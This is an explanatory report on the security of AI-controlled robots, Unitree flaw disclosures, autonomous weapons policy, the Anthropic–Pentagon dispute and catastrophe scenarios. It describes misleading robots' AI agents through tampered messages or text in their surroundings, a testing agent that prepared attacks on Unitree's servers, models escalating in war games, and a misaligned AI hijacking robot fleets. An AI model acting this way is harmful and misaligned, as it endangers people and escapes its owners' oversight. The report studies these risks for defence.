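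Someone who controls the AI agent, or who can alter the messages between the agent and the robots, does not need to break into the robots, because they carry out the commands they receive. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in AI-driven robots, describes how an attacker could alter the messages between a vacuum cleaner and the cloud LLM it used, hiding an obstacle from the model or replacing its safe reply with an unsafe motor command. Text or images in a robot's surroundings can also mislead the model that controls it, as Recorded Future reports from tests on self-driving cars and drones.

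Few of the known flaws require an intruder to touch the robot. In December 2026 a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Intruders could exploit 79% of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 65% needed neither a login nor any action by the user. Only half of the 255 had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Published flaws are not a random sample, and makers may have fixed some without saying so, but the gap is large enough to suggest that robot makers are slower to fix flaws.

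### The Unitree disclosures

Unitree, a Chinese company, has received more attention than other makers, partly because researchers can afford its robots. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of the robots. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Recorded Future also lists the R1.

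All these robots used the same secret keys for setting up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, so anyone who knew the keys could pose as an authorised user. The four models also shared firmware, the software built into a device. According to NVD, the American government's database of software flaws, all of Unitree's firmware comes from the same original code. An intruder could therefore take over a two-legged robot in the same way as a four-legged one.

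Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. British police in Nottinghamshire had already begun testing a Go2, and Makris says they ignored his attempts to warn them.

In the programme of the Chaos Computer Club's 2025 congress, researchers Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao said a flaw in Unitree's cloud service had let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. They also gained full control by misleading the AI agent built into the robots.

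In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warned that someone could alter Unitree's update packages and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every current Unitree product. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a notice from the hacker group that registered the flaw, nobody had published a way to get an altered package into the update process, but an attacker who found one could update robots in the field at will. The group had not told Unitree about the flaw, citing the company's past hostility to such reports.

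On 27 August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the ordinary G1. One worked over the local network and the other began over Bluetooth. An intruder now needed the key for that particular robot, but Unitree's cloud service would give it to anyone with a Unitree account without checking who owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

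Unitree added that check in July, before Laflamme published. Since then, an intruder using the Bluetooth route has needed an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Unitree took longer to fix the flaws on the robot itself. On 2 September, Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported that Unitree had patches ready for most of these flaws, but that it was unclear whether owners could install them. Modern Robotics later reported that firmware released on 1 September blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself.

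Unitree handled this disclosure much better than the one in 2025. According to Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, it paid Laflamme a reward, and he described the cooperation as close to ideal. Laflamme also listed what an intruder could do with the robot, including spying through its cameras and microphones, changing how it moves and disabling collision detection. The robot weighs about 40 kg, so it could injure someone if its collision detection were disabled.

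#### Has an attack spread between robots?

Makris and Finisterre warned that a hijacked robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Their published example only restarted a robot. Laflamme had one G1 attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room, and the July fix to the cloud service breaks his method. Recorded Future describes demonstrations at a conference in Shanghai in which an attack spread to nearby robots, including some that nobody was using.

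No documented attack has spread from robot to robot outside tests. At the end of August, Rescana's *Critical Active Exploitation Alert Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Vulnerabilities* stated, despite its title, that only researchers had used the two G1 flaws. This is only moderately reassuring, because a hijacked robot that kept working normally could easily go unnoticed. People have hijacked simpler robots outside tests. In one case, a hacker remotely made Ecovacs vacuum cleaners shout obscenities and racial slurs.

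### What the G1 sends to its maker

A robot can also send information to outsiders without being hacked. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 contacted two servers within five seconds of starting and sent a report every five minutes without notifying the operator. They recorded ten minutes of this traffic on 9 September 2025. Each report contained about 4.6 KB of data on the battery, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, the computer's workload and which software services were running.

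The paper also describes the G1 as a surveillance device that could send sound, video and maps of its surroundings abroad. The robot had software to capture and stream all three, but the team acknowledges that its limited inspection could not confirm that any of this data left the building. Later accounts often omit this caveat. Recorded Future, for example, wrote in a picture caption that researchers found the G1 "quietly transmitting audio, video, and sensor data".

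The paper's figures don't show whether the main connection carried more than the reports. Reports of 4.6 KB every five minutes add up to about 1.3 MB a day, but the paper also gives a rate of 1.03 Mbit/s for the connection. That rate could carry simple video and, if sustained, would amount to about 11 GB a day. Either the connection reached it only in short bursts, or it carried much more than the reports. A longer recording would show which.

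Unitree replied that its robots work offline unless the user authorises an internet connection. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, the company said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. Most of the recorded data could count as health status. But Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors say the servers are Chinese, and their paper also conflicts with Unitree's account on whether the user has agreed to send the data.

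The connection also coordinates software updates, so whoever controls the server has a possible route into the robot. The robot may also provide a route into the server. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed an AI agent for security testing on the G1, and it used the robot's position inside Unitree's network to look for ways to attack the company's servers. It prepared these attacks but did not carry them out. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which developed the agent, so he has a commercial interest in presenting it as powerful.

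### Why a shared flaw matters more in a fleet

Suppose each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of being taken over in a given year. If every robot has different flaws, so that the takeovers are independent, the owner loses control of one robot a year on average, and the chance of losing ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share one flaw and an intruder uses it on all of them or none, the average is still one robot a year, but the owner has a 1% chance of losing the whole fleet at once.

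Robots share flaws because they run identical software and because they are managed centrally. A server that assigns a hundred robots can also misdirect all of them. Automatic updates can install a malicious change everywhere before anyone notices. Isola argues that an improvement to one model reaches every robot it controls, and the same is true of sabotage. But central systems also speed up repairs. Shark protected all its vacuums by changing its servers, so owners did not have to install anything.

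An attack that spreads from robot to robot by Bluetooth is slower than one through a server, which can reach robots in different countries at once. If each hijacked robot took over one more every minute, the number of hijacked robots could grow from one to 1,024 in ten minutes, but only if each always had a new robot in range.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) models the spread of an attack from robot to robot as an epidemic. If a hijacked robot takes over others at a rate β, the average time to the next takeover is 1/β, and the survey says defenders must detect the first hijacked robot in less time than that. This condition is too weak if the time to the next takeover varies randomly. In the simplest random model, the chance that the attack has spread by time t is 1 − e^(−βt), which is 63% when t = 1/β. To keep it below 10%, defenders must detect and isolate the first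 robot within about a tenth of 1/β, which is six seconds if the average time to the next takeover is a minute.

The survey's target is to limit an attack to one additional robot within 30 seconds. Current designs are far from meeting it because they treat each robot as isolated and cannot compare suspicious behaviour across a fleet or quarantine part of the fleet.

A hijacked robot can also disrupt a fleet without infecting any other machine. *SoK* notes that one false report can cause failures throughout a team. In the warehouse, a hijacked drone could falsely report that the upper floor is empty, and the orchestrator would send the other robots elsewhere.

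### Defences and their limits

A digital signature lets a robot check who sent a command. The controller uses a private key to compute a number from the command, and the robot checks this number with a matching public key. If anyone changes the command on the way, the check fails. Each command also needs a sequence number or a timestamp, since an intruder could otherwise record a valid command and send it again later.

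Signatures cannot stop an intruder from blocking messages, and they don't protect the robot once the private key is stolen. *SoK* describes an experiment in which a tampered software package stole a robot's security credentials, which allowed false control messages to pass as genuine.

Giving each robot its own key should prevent a key stolen from one machine from opening all the others, but it helps only if the server also checks which robots each user may control. Separate keys would have limited the damage in September 2025, when the robots shared their keys. Two other systems failed despite having them. Laflamme needed a different key for each G1, but Unitree's server gave out keys to the wrong people. Shark's vacuums had separate certificates, but Shark's server accepted one vacuum's certificate for commands to another.

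Updates need signatures too, because encryption alone does not show who made them. An attacker could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's update packages and use it to produce an altered package that looked genuine. With signatures, the robot stores only the public key, which can verify an update but not sign one.

An intruder might still install an old, genuine version with a known flaw. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, therefore recommends that robots reject earlier versions. It also recommends testing updates in a simulation first. But if someone breaks into the maker's signing system, every robot will accept a malicious update signed there as genuine.

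Owners can also keep robots on a separate network. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to use isolated Wi-Fi and switch off Bluetooth, and said they might have to hack their own robots to secure them properly. Isolation protects against attacks from the internet, but not against someone already on the isolated network, as the Vision 60 flaws show. It also conflicts with the idea of a general AI that can use any robot, since an AI in a distant data centre can't reach an isolated robot. An owner can allow a connection only to that AI's servers, but anyone who takes over those servers can then use the connection.

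Removing unnecessary functions gives an intruder fewer ways in. One of the two G1 flaws began in the robot's chatbot service, which a robot that only moves boxes doesn't need. Owners can also limit an AI agent to the skills its task requires. These limits don't prevent misuse of the remaining functions. For example, a robot that can only drive can still block a fire exit. An intruder with full control can also remove any limit that exists only in the robot's software. *From bits to atoms* therefore recommends hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that prevent certain movements regardless of the software's commands.

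Logs help an owner identify which account or key gave a harmful command, and revocation cancels that account or key. Both help only after an intruder has acted, and perhaps after the attack has spread. An intruder with full control of a robot could delete logs stored on it, so the owner should store them elsewhere. Makris warned that such an intruder could also prevent the robot from installing new firmware. A robot without a connection may keep accepting a revoked key, but a key that expires after a few minutes avoids this problem.

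None of these measures protects against a dangerous controller that is authorised, such as a malicious owner or an AI with harmful aims. Its commands carry valid signatures, come from the right account and stay within its permissions, so the robot accepts them. Allowing fewer functions would limit the harm, but the controller could still misuse those it needs for its work. Logs would record what happened, but someone would have to read them and still be able to stop the robots.

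## How are combat robots controlled, and may they attack without a human decision?

A person still steers most combat robots and chooses what they attack. But many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine can complete an attack by themselves after a pilot has picked the target, and reports from the summer of 2026 describe drones that may have found their targets alone. No treaty specifically forbids robots that attack without a human decision, although the general laws of war still apply. American policy allows such robots after special reviews.

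### Who steers and who chooses the target

A combat robot can have one controller for its movements and another for its weapon:

| Machine | Who steers | Who chooses the target | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack drone | A pilot, by video | The pilot | Common practice |
| Drone with last-phase guidance | The pilot, then on-board software | Usually the pilot | Press reports |
| Ukrainian "Terminator" drones, June 2026 | On-board AI | On-board AI | A developer's claim |
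| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | On-board software | Unclear | The wreckage |
| Armed ground robots in Ukraine | A remote operator | The operator | Accounts from army units |
| Phantom MK-1 humanoid | The robot handles movement and navigation | Nobody, as its tests were non-combat | The maker's account |

Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. The pilot has normally chosen the target by then, so the software only has to steer the drone to it. Drones can do serious harm without full autonomy. The article also cites a UN report that attributes more than 80% of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, some of them by semi-autonomous drones.

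Two incidents seem to go further. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a report of 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones. According to the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones had no communications link and used on-board AI to identify and attack targets. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy has an obvious interest in such a story, and no independent account confirms it.

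In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip in the wreckage but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded, probably correctly, that the drone had guided itself. But the missing antenna doesn't show that the drone chose its target, since someone could have entered a fixed target before launch and the cameras could have been used only for navigation.

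#### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry supplies. Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ*, citing the Ukrainian state outlet United24, reports thousands of robot missions in January 2026 alone, mainly to deliver ammunition, weapons and other supplies to the front.

Some ground robots are used in combat. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said that in December 2024 it attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with ground robots and drones but no infantry. In late 2025, another Ukrainian unit said that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about six weeks. Both units said that humans controlled the machines remotely. Such teleoperated robots need a working link to fight.

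#### Phantom, a humanoid for military work

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup, sent two Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026. The company calls this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) says the tests covered non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, and showed that the robot needed stronger joints, a longer battery life and the ability to get up by itself after a fall. The robot could carry only 20 kg and had no waterproofing, according to Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US*, which relays a report by CNBC.

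Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, told CNBC that a humanoid could be useful in stairwells, basements and narrow corridors, which are designed for human bodies. This is a reasonable argument for the humanoid shape, but the trials did not test whether a humanoid can fight in such spaces.

Claims about an armed Phantom come from the company. According to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, a co-founder told TIME that the robot could use pistols, shotguns and rifles. The company says that a human keeps the final decision on the use of force, but its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told CNBC that the robots will have to make fully autonomous decisions in some time-critical situations.

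Foundation unveiled a stronger model, the MK2, in November 2026 and plans to start early production in early 2027. The company ran short of cash in late October and delayed some wages, so its earlier target of up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027 looks unrealistic.

### How jamming changes the design

Most drones need a radio link for the pilot's commands and the video. As a drone approaches a jammer beside the target, the jamming becomes stronger relative to the pilot's signal. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the target and the jammer is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. Halfway there, the drone receives both signals equally strongly. With 500 metres to go, the jamming is 361 times as strong. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. For both reasons, the link tends to fail near the target, when the drone needs its last corrections.

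Designers can replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that carries commands and video and unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, and the enemy can't find the pilot by tracing a radio signal. Russian forces began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. A person can keep full control until impact. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, often to 10 to 20 km.

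Alternatively, the drone can finish the attack without a link. In the simpler version, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and a tracking program follows that patch of the image and corrects the flight path. At 100 km/h, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds. A person has decided what to attack, but the tracker can lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

A recognition program selects a target itself by comparing the camera image with categories it has learned, such as tanks or people. It may need no hardware beyond the camera and small computer that a tracking drone already carries. An army that fits its drones with trackers to counter jamming can therefore turn some of them into autonomous weapons later through a software update. This makes a ban on such weapons hard to verify from the outside.

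Ground robots have the same weakness. РБК-Україна's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* lists jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the threats to Phantom.

### What happens when one operator supervises many machines

A pilot who flies a drone by video can handle only one at a time. If the drone can hold its course, follow a route and search an area without help, the operator just has to respond to occasional requests. When each machine runs alone for N seconds and then needs I seconds of attention, one person can supervise at most (N + I)/I machines. For example, the limit is 20 machines if each runs alone for nine and a half minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention.

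At that limit the operator never rests, and requests pile up because they don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose each drone reports a possible target once every ten minutes on average, and the operator needs an average of 20 seconds to judge it. The simplest queueing model gives these times:

| Drones | Average time between reports | Average time from report to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 21 seconds |
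| 10 | 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| 28 | 21 seconds | 5 minutes |

A moving target may be gone after a minute, and a drone in its last 500 metres has only 18 seconds left. The army then has to employ more operators, accept missed targets, shorten each judgement or change what the operator does. A "human in the loop" system waits for approval before it attacks, while a "human on the loop" system attacks unless someone stops it. If the weapon in this example waited 15 seconds for a veto, an operator who needed 20 seconds to decide would be too late even with one drone.

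Human approval can become a formality when it is given quickly. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person that an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. If the officer's account is right, a person approved every attack but had little time to find a mistake.

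The American campaign against Iran shows how fast targeting can now be. US Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from AI. That is one every 86 seconds on average, although many people worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets long before.

### Language models that assign military missions

Armies have shown interest in using language models to assign drones, but there is little public evidence that they have done so in combat. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the American military's office for buying commercial technology, announced a prize of up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for groups of unmanned vehicles. The announcement is not evidence that such a system works.

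In June the Pentagon announced AI tools for battle management and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described them as a network of AI agents that would give commands faster access to information but leave targeting decisions to people, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has also used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war. Neither account describes a language model sending armed drones on missions.

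Most of the published experiments are simulations. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had GPT-4 models, which are now old, plan battles in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. The models produced plans within seconds and scored higher than programs trained by trial and error, but their side suffered more casualties. The closest tests on real robots, such as the Johns Hopkins search for a cold bag, involved no weapons.

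The mistakes language models made with simulated fleets would be more serious in an attack. For example, a model that ended a search too early could miss civilians in an area that the plan treats as empty.

An AI that assigns robots to tasks can also make part of the targeting decision before anyone approves a strike. If it sends an armed drone to one of five suspicious houses, the operator sees video from that house and decides whether to fire, but may never learn why the AI rejected the other four. Requiring a person to approve each attack therefore leaves much of the choice to the AI, unless that person can also examine the assignment.

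### What American policy allows

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, these weapons are reviewed to check whether their design allows this.

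The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Press reports often get this wrong. For example, bzh.life states that Pentagon rules let automated systems fire only after a human gives permission. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then let the weapon find the targets.

Under the first edition, from 2012, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that lost its link could continue against a target that an authorised person had already selected, but it could not select a new one. Tracking software that follows a marked tank would satisfy this rule. The Terminator drones, as their developer describes them, would count as fully autonomous weapons and need the stricter review. The department issued a new edition in January 2023. Garamone (2023) wrote in an official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons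 System Directive*, that the directive's core remained unchanged.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive again and requires a review every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No revised text is publicly known, and it is unclear whether the department has issued one. The law firm thinks the order could signal a major change. The memorandum calls for AI to be reliable and controllable and for the chain of command to be preserved, but it doesn't settle whether a person must approve an attack.

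US military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. A targeting manual revised in April 2026 anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg, which reviewed the unpublished text. The manual says that faster wars and rival armies' AI may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but contains none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This does not necessarily contradict the manual, whose new chapter is about the future.

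The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command for these weapons, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target date is 1 October 2027, and a project called Agincourt is preparing for the command, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The day after Hegseth's announcement, the Army ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028. Project Agincourt's leaders have since set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

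Oversight has not kept pace. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a directive that relies on judgement and review still needs staff to carry it out.

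### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude, its general AI model, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms. The company refused, and on 3 March he declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk.

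Anthropic argues that AI models are not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), the Pentagon's position is that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Unlike a company, an elected government is accountable for its wars, and a model that refused an order during an operation could cost lives. But a model's maker may know its weaknesses better than the military does, and a model can perform badly even when its use is legal.

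The courts reached different results under two laws:

| Court | Date in 2026 | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, California | 27 August | For Anthropic | The designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | 25 September | For the government, 2 to 1 | The second law covers a risk from "any person", with no need for hostile intent |

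The California judge, Rita Lin, found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court applied the broader law and thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic couldn't access the model after delivery. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

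By 13 November, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The two rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they don't settle whether Claude or any other AI may control a weapon.

The government has since made its position general policy. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. A supplier's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard against autonomous weapons in the United States. The military can switch suppliers or adapt an open-source model, and the memorandum encourages both.

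### The talks in Geneva

The general laws of war already apply to robots. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

Countries have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. At its Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Decisions need consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the proposal. Russia's procedural objections had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled, according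 to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although its own forces reportedly used the Terminator drones.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). This is some progress, because the experts now have to write a text and not just discuss the subject. But the same consensus rule applies, so the countries that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028.

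Support is much wider in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. These resolutions are not binding. Some observers and former military officials suggest that states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Convention, but the main producers of the weapons would probably not join.

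The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules within a year. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people, and restrict the rest. They would outlaw the Terminator attack described above if the developer's account is true. A drone that follows a tank marked by its pilot would remain legal, because a person selected the target.

### The arguments for and against

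The case for autonomy is clearest when a human would react too slowly. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 1.5 km in five seconds, so since about 1980 warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot at such missiles automatically. Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept these guns and still object to autonomous attacks on people, few of which have to happen within five seconds. A fast missile over open sea is also easy to recognise, whereas a person in a village may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

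Supporters also argue that a weapon must keep working when its link is cut, because otherwise the enemy could defeat every drone with jammers. This is a strong argument for on-board guidance but a weaker one for on-board target selection, because a tracker can complete an attack that a person has already chosen. However, a tracker only works for targets that a pilot can see in advance. An army that wants drones to hunt for moving vehicles far behind a jammed front line would need recognition software or a very long cable.

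A machine might also make fewer mistakes than a soldier. It doesn't panic, get tired or want revenge, and it can wait for a clearer view because it has no life to protect. According to the June memorandum, AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Human judgement is clearly fallible. Even Ramos (2026), who served in an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, defends it in an essay titled *We Shot the Wrong People*.

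Critics reply that recognition is hardest where fighters are rare. Suppose a program correctly identifies 95% of fighters but mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. In a town with ten fighters and 1,000 civilians, it would mark nine or ten fighters and about 50 civilians, so about five out of six marked people would be civilians. A soldier with the same error rates would do no better, but soldiers can ask questions, call a colleague or notice that almost everyone they suspect is unarmed. An enemy can also deceive the software with camouflage, and one mistake in a shared model can repeat across a whole fleet. Homeland Security News Wire adds that if a weapon keeps learning in the field, tests done before deployment may no longer show how it behaves. Armies have published too little combat data to show whether machines make fewer errors than soldiers.

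Critics who think machines should never decide to kill argue that a person has a right not to die by the decision of a program that can't understand what a life is, however accurate it is. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said that the UN Secretary-General regards machines that target and kill people as a "moral red line", according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. Supporters reply that a landmine or an artillery shell doesn't understand its victim either, and that the victim would presumably rather survive because of an accurate machine than die because of a careless soldier. The artillery comparison is imperfect, because a gunner decides to fire at a particular place. Landmines are a closer comparison, but most countries have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty.

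Accountability is a more practical problem. If an autonomous drone kills civilians, the commander may not have known what it would attack, and the programmer may never have heard of the mission. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge, so possibly nobody would be guilty. Under the June memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible. That works if they can roughly predict what the weapon will do, but blaming a commander for behaviour that nobody could foresee would be unfair and would not prevent the next case. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, therefore look to limits built into the weapon and oversight throughout its life, as well as meaningful human control. Limiting a weapon's area and operating time, for instance, makes its behaviour easier to foresee.

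Faster decisions could also escalate a conflict before leaders have time to stop it. Geiss warns that opaque AI systems increase the risk of miscalculation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five language models played the leaders of fictional countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now outdated, and a simulated game is weak evidence about a real crisis.

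Robots can also make restraint easier, because losing one kills no soldier. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and noted that the drone had carried no crew. But experts told TIME that humanoid soldiers may also make leaders more willing to start a war, because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. Both effects come from removing people from the battlefield, so they apply to teleoperated robots too. The risk of reacting too fast is specific to weapons that choose their own targets, and a pause for human approval would reduce it.

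## Could an AI that controlled many robots cause a catastrophe?

Today's cars and drones could kill many people if an AI, or a person using an AI, took control of enough of them. Seizing a country with robots would take far more machines than are now available, and running power stations and chip factories without people would take robots much more skilful than today's. There is no public record of an AI attempting either, so the case for these larger dangers rests on scenarios and arguments.

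Control of many robots could lead to a catastrophe by three routes:

1. People hijack robots that belong to others, using AI to find flaws or direct the machines.
2. An AI with authority over robots pursues goals that its owners did not intend. Researchers call such an AI misaligned.
3. A few people use obedient robots to seize power.

The routes can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI could also hijack robots that nobody had assigned to it.

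### Attacks with hijacked robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND list what hijackers might do, by type of attacker and severity:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare with AI and robots |
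| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | One or a few assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

Vermeer and colleagues give no probabilities for these scenarios, and they leave out armies of robots that a state builds for itself. The milder scenarios don't require AGI, since someone who hijacked a camera drone could already use it to follow a person home. Using hijacked robots would also reduce the attacker's own risk of injury or arrest.

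The most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks there. Other driverless vehicles block the highways and keep out the emergency services, while driverless locomotives block the railway. The blast, fire or chemicals would endanger the million people who live or work nearby. The attack would also damage a significant part of the country's oil refining and disrupt a third of its container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people trained to do them.

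The scenario skips some difficult steps. Someone has to obtain the explosives and load them onto the machines, and hijacking a robot doesn't make either step much easier. The attack also needs several kinds of machine, probably from different makers, to arrive at the right time. A flaw like those in Unitree's robots might let an attacker control thousands of similar machines, but not other kinds, such as locomotives.

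An attack in 2025 shows that a fairly small number of robots can do serious damage, but also how much preparation this can take. On 1 June, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia, and damaged or destroyed some heavy bombers. People fitted the explosives, smuggled the drones into Russia and piloted them. Ukraine said the operation took about a year and a half to prepare.

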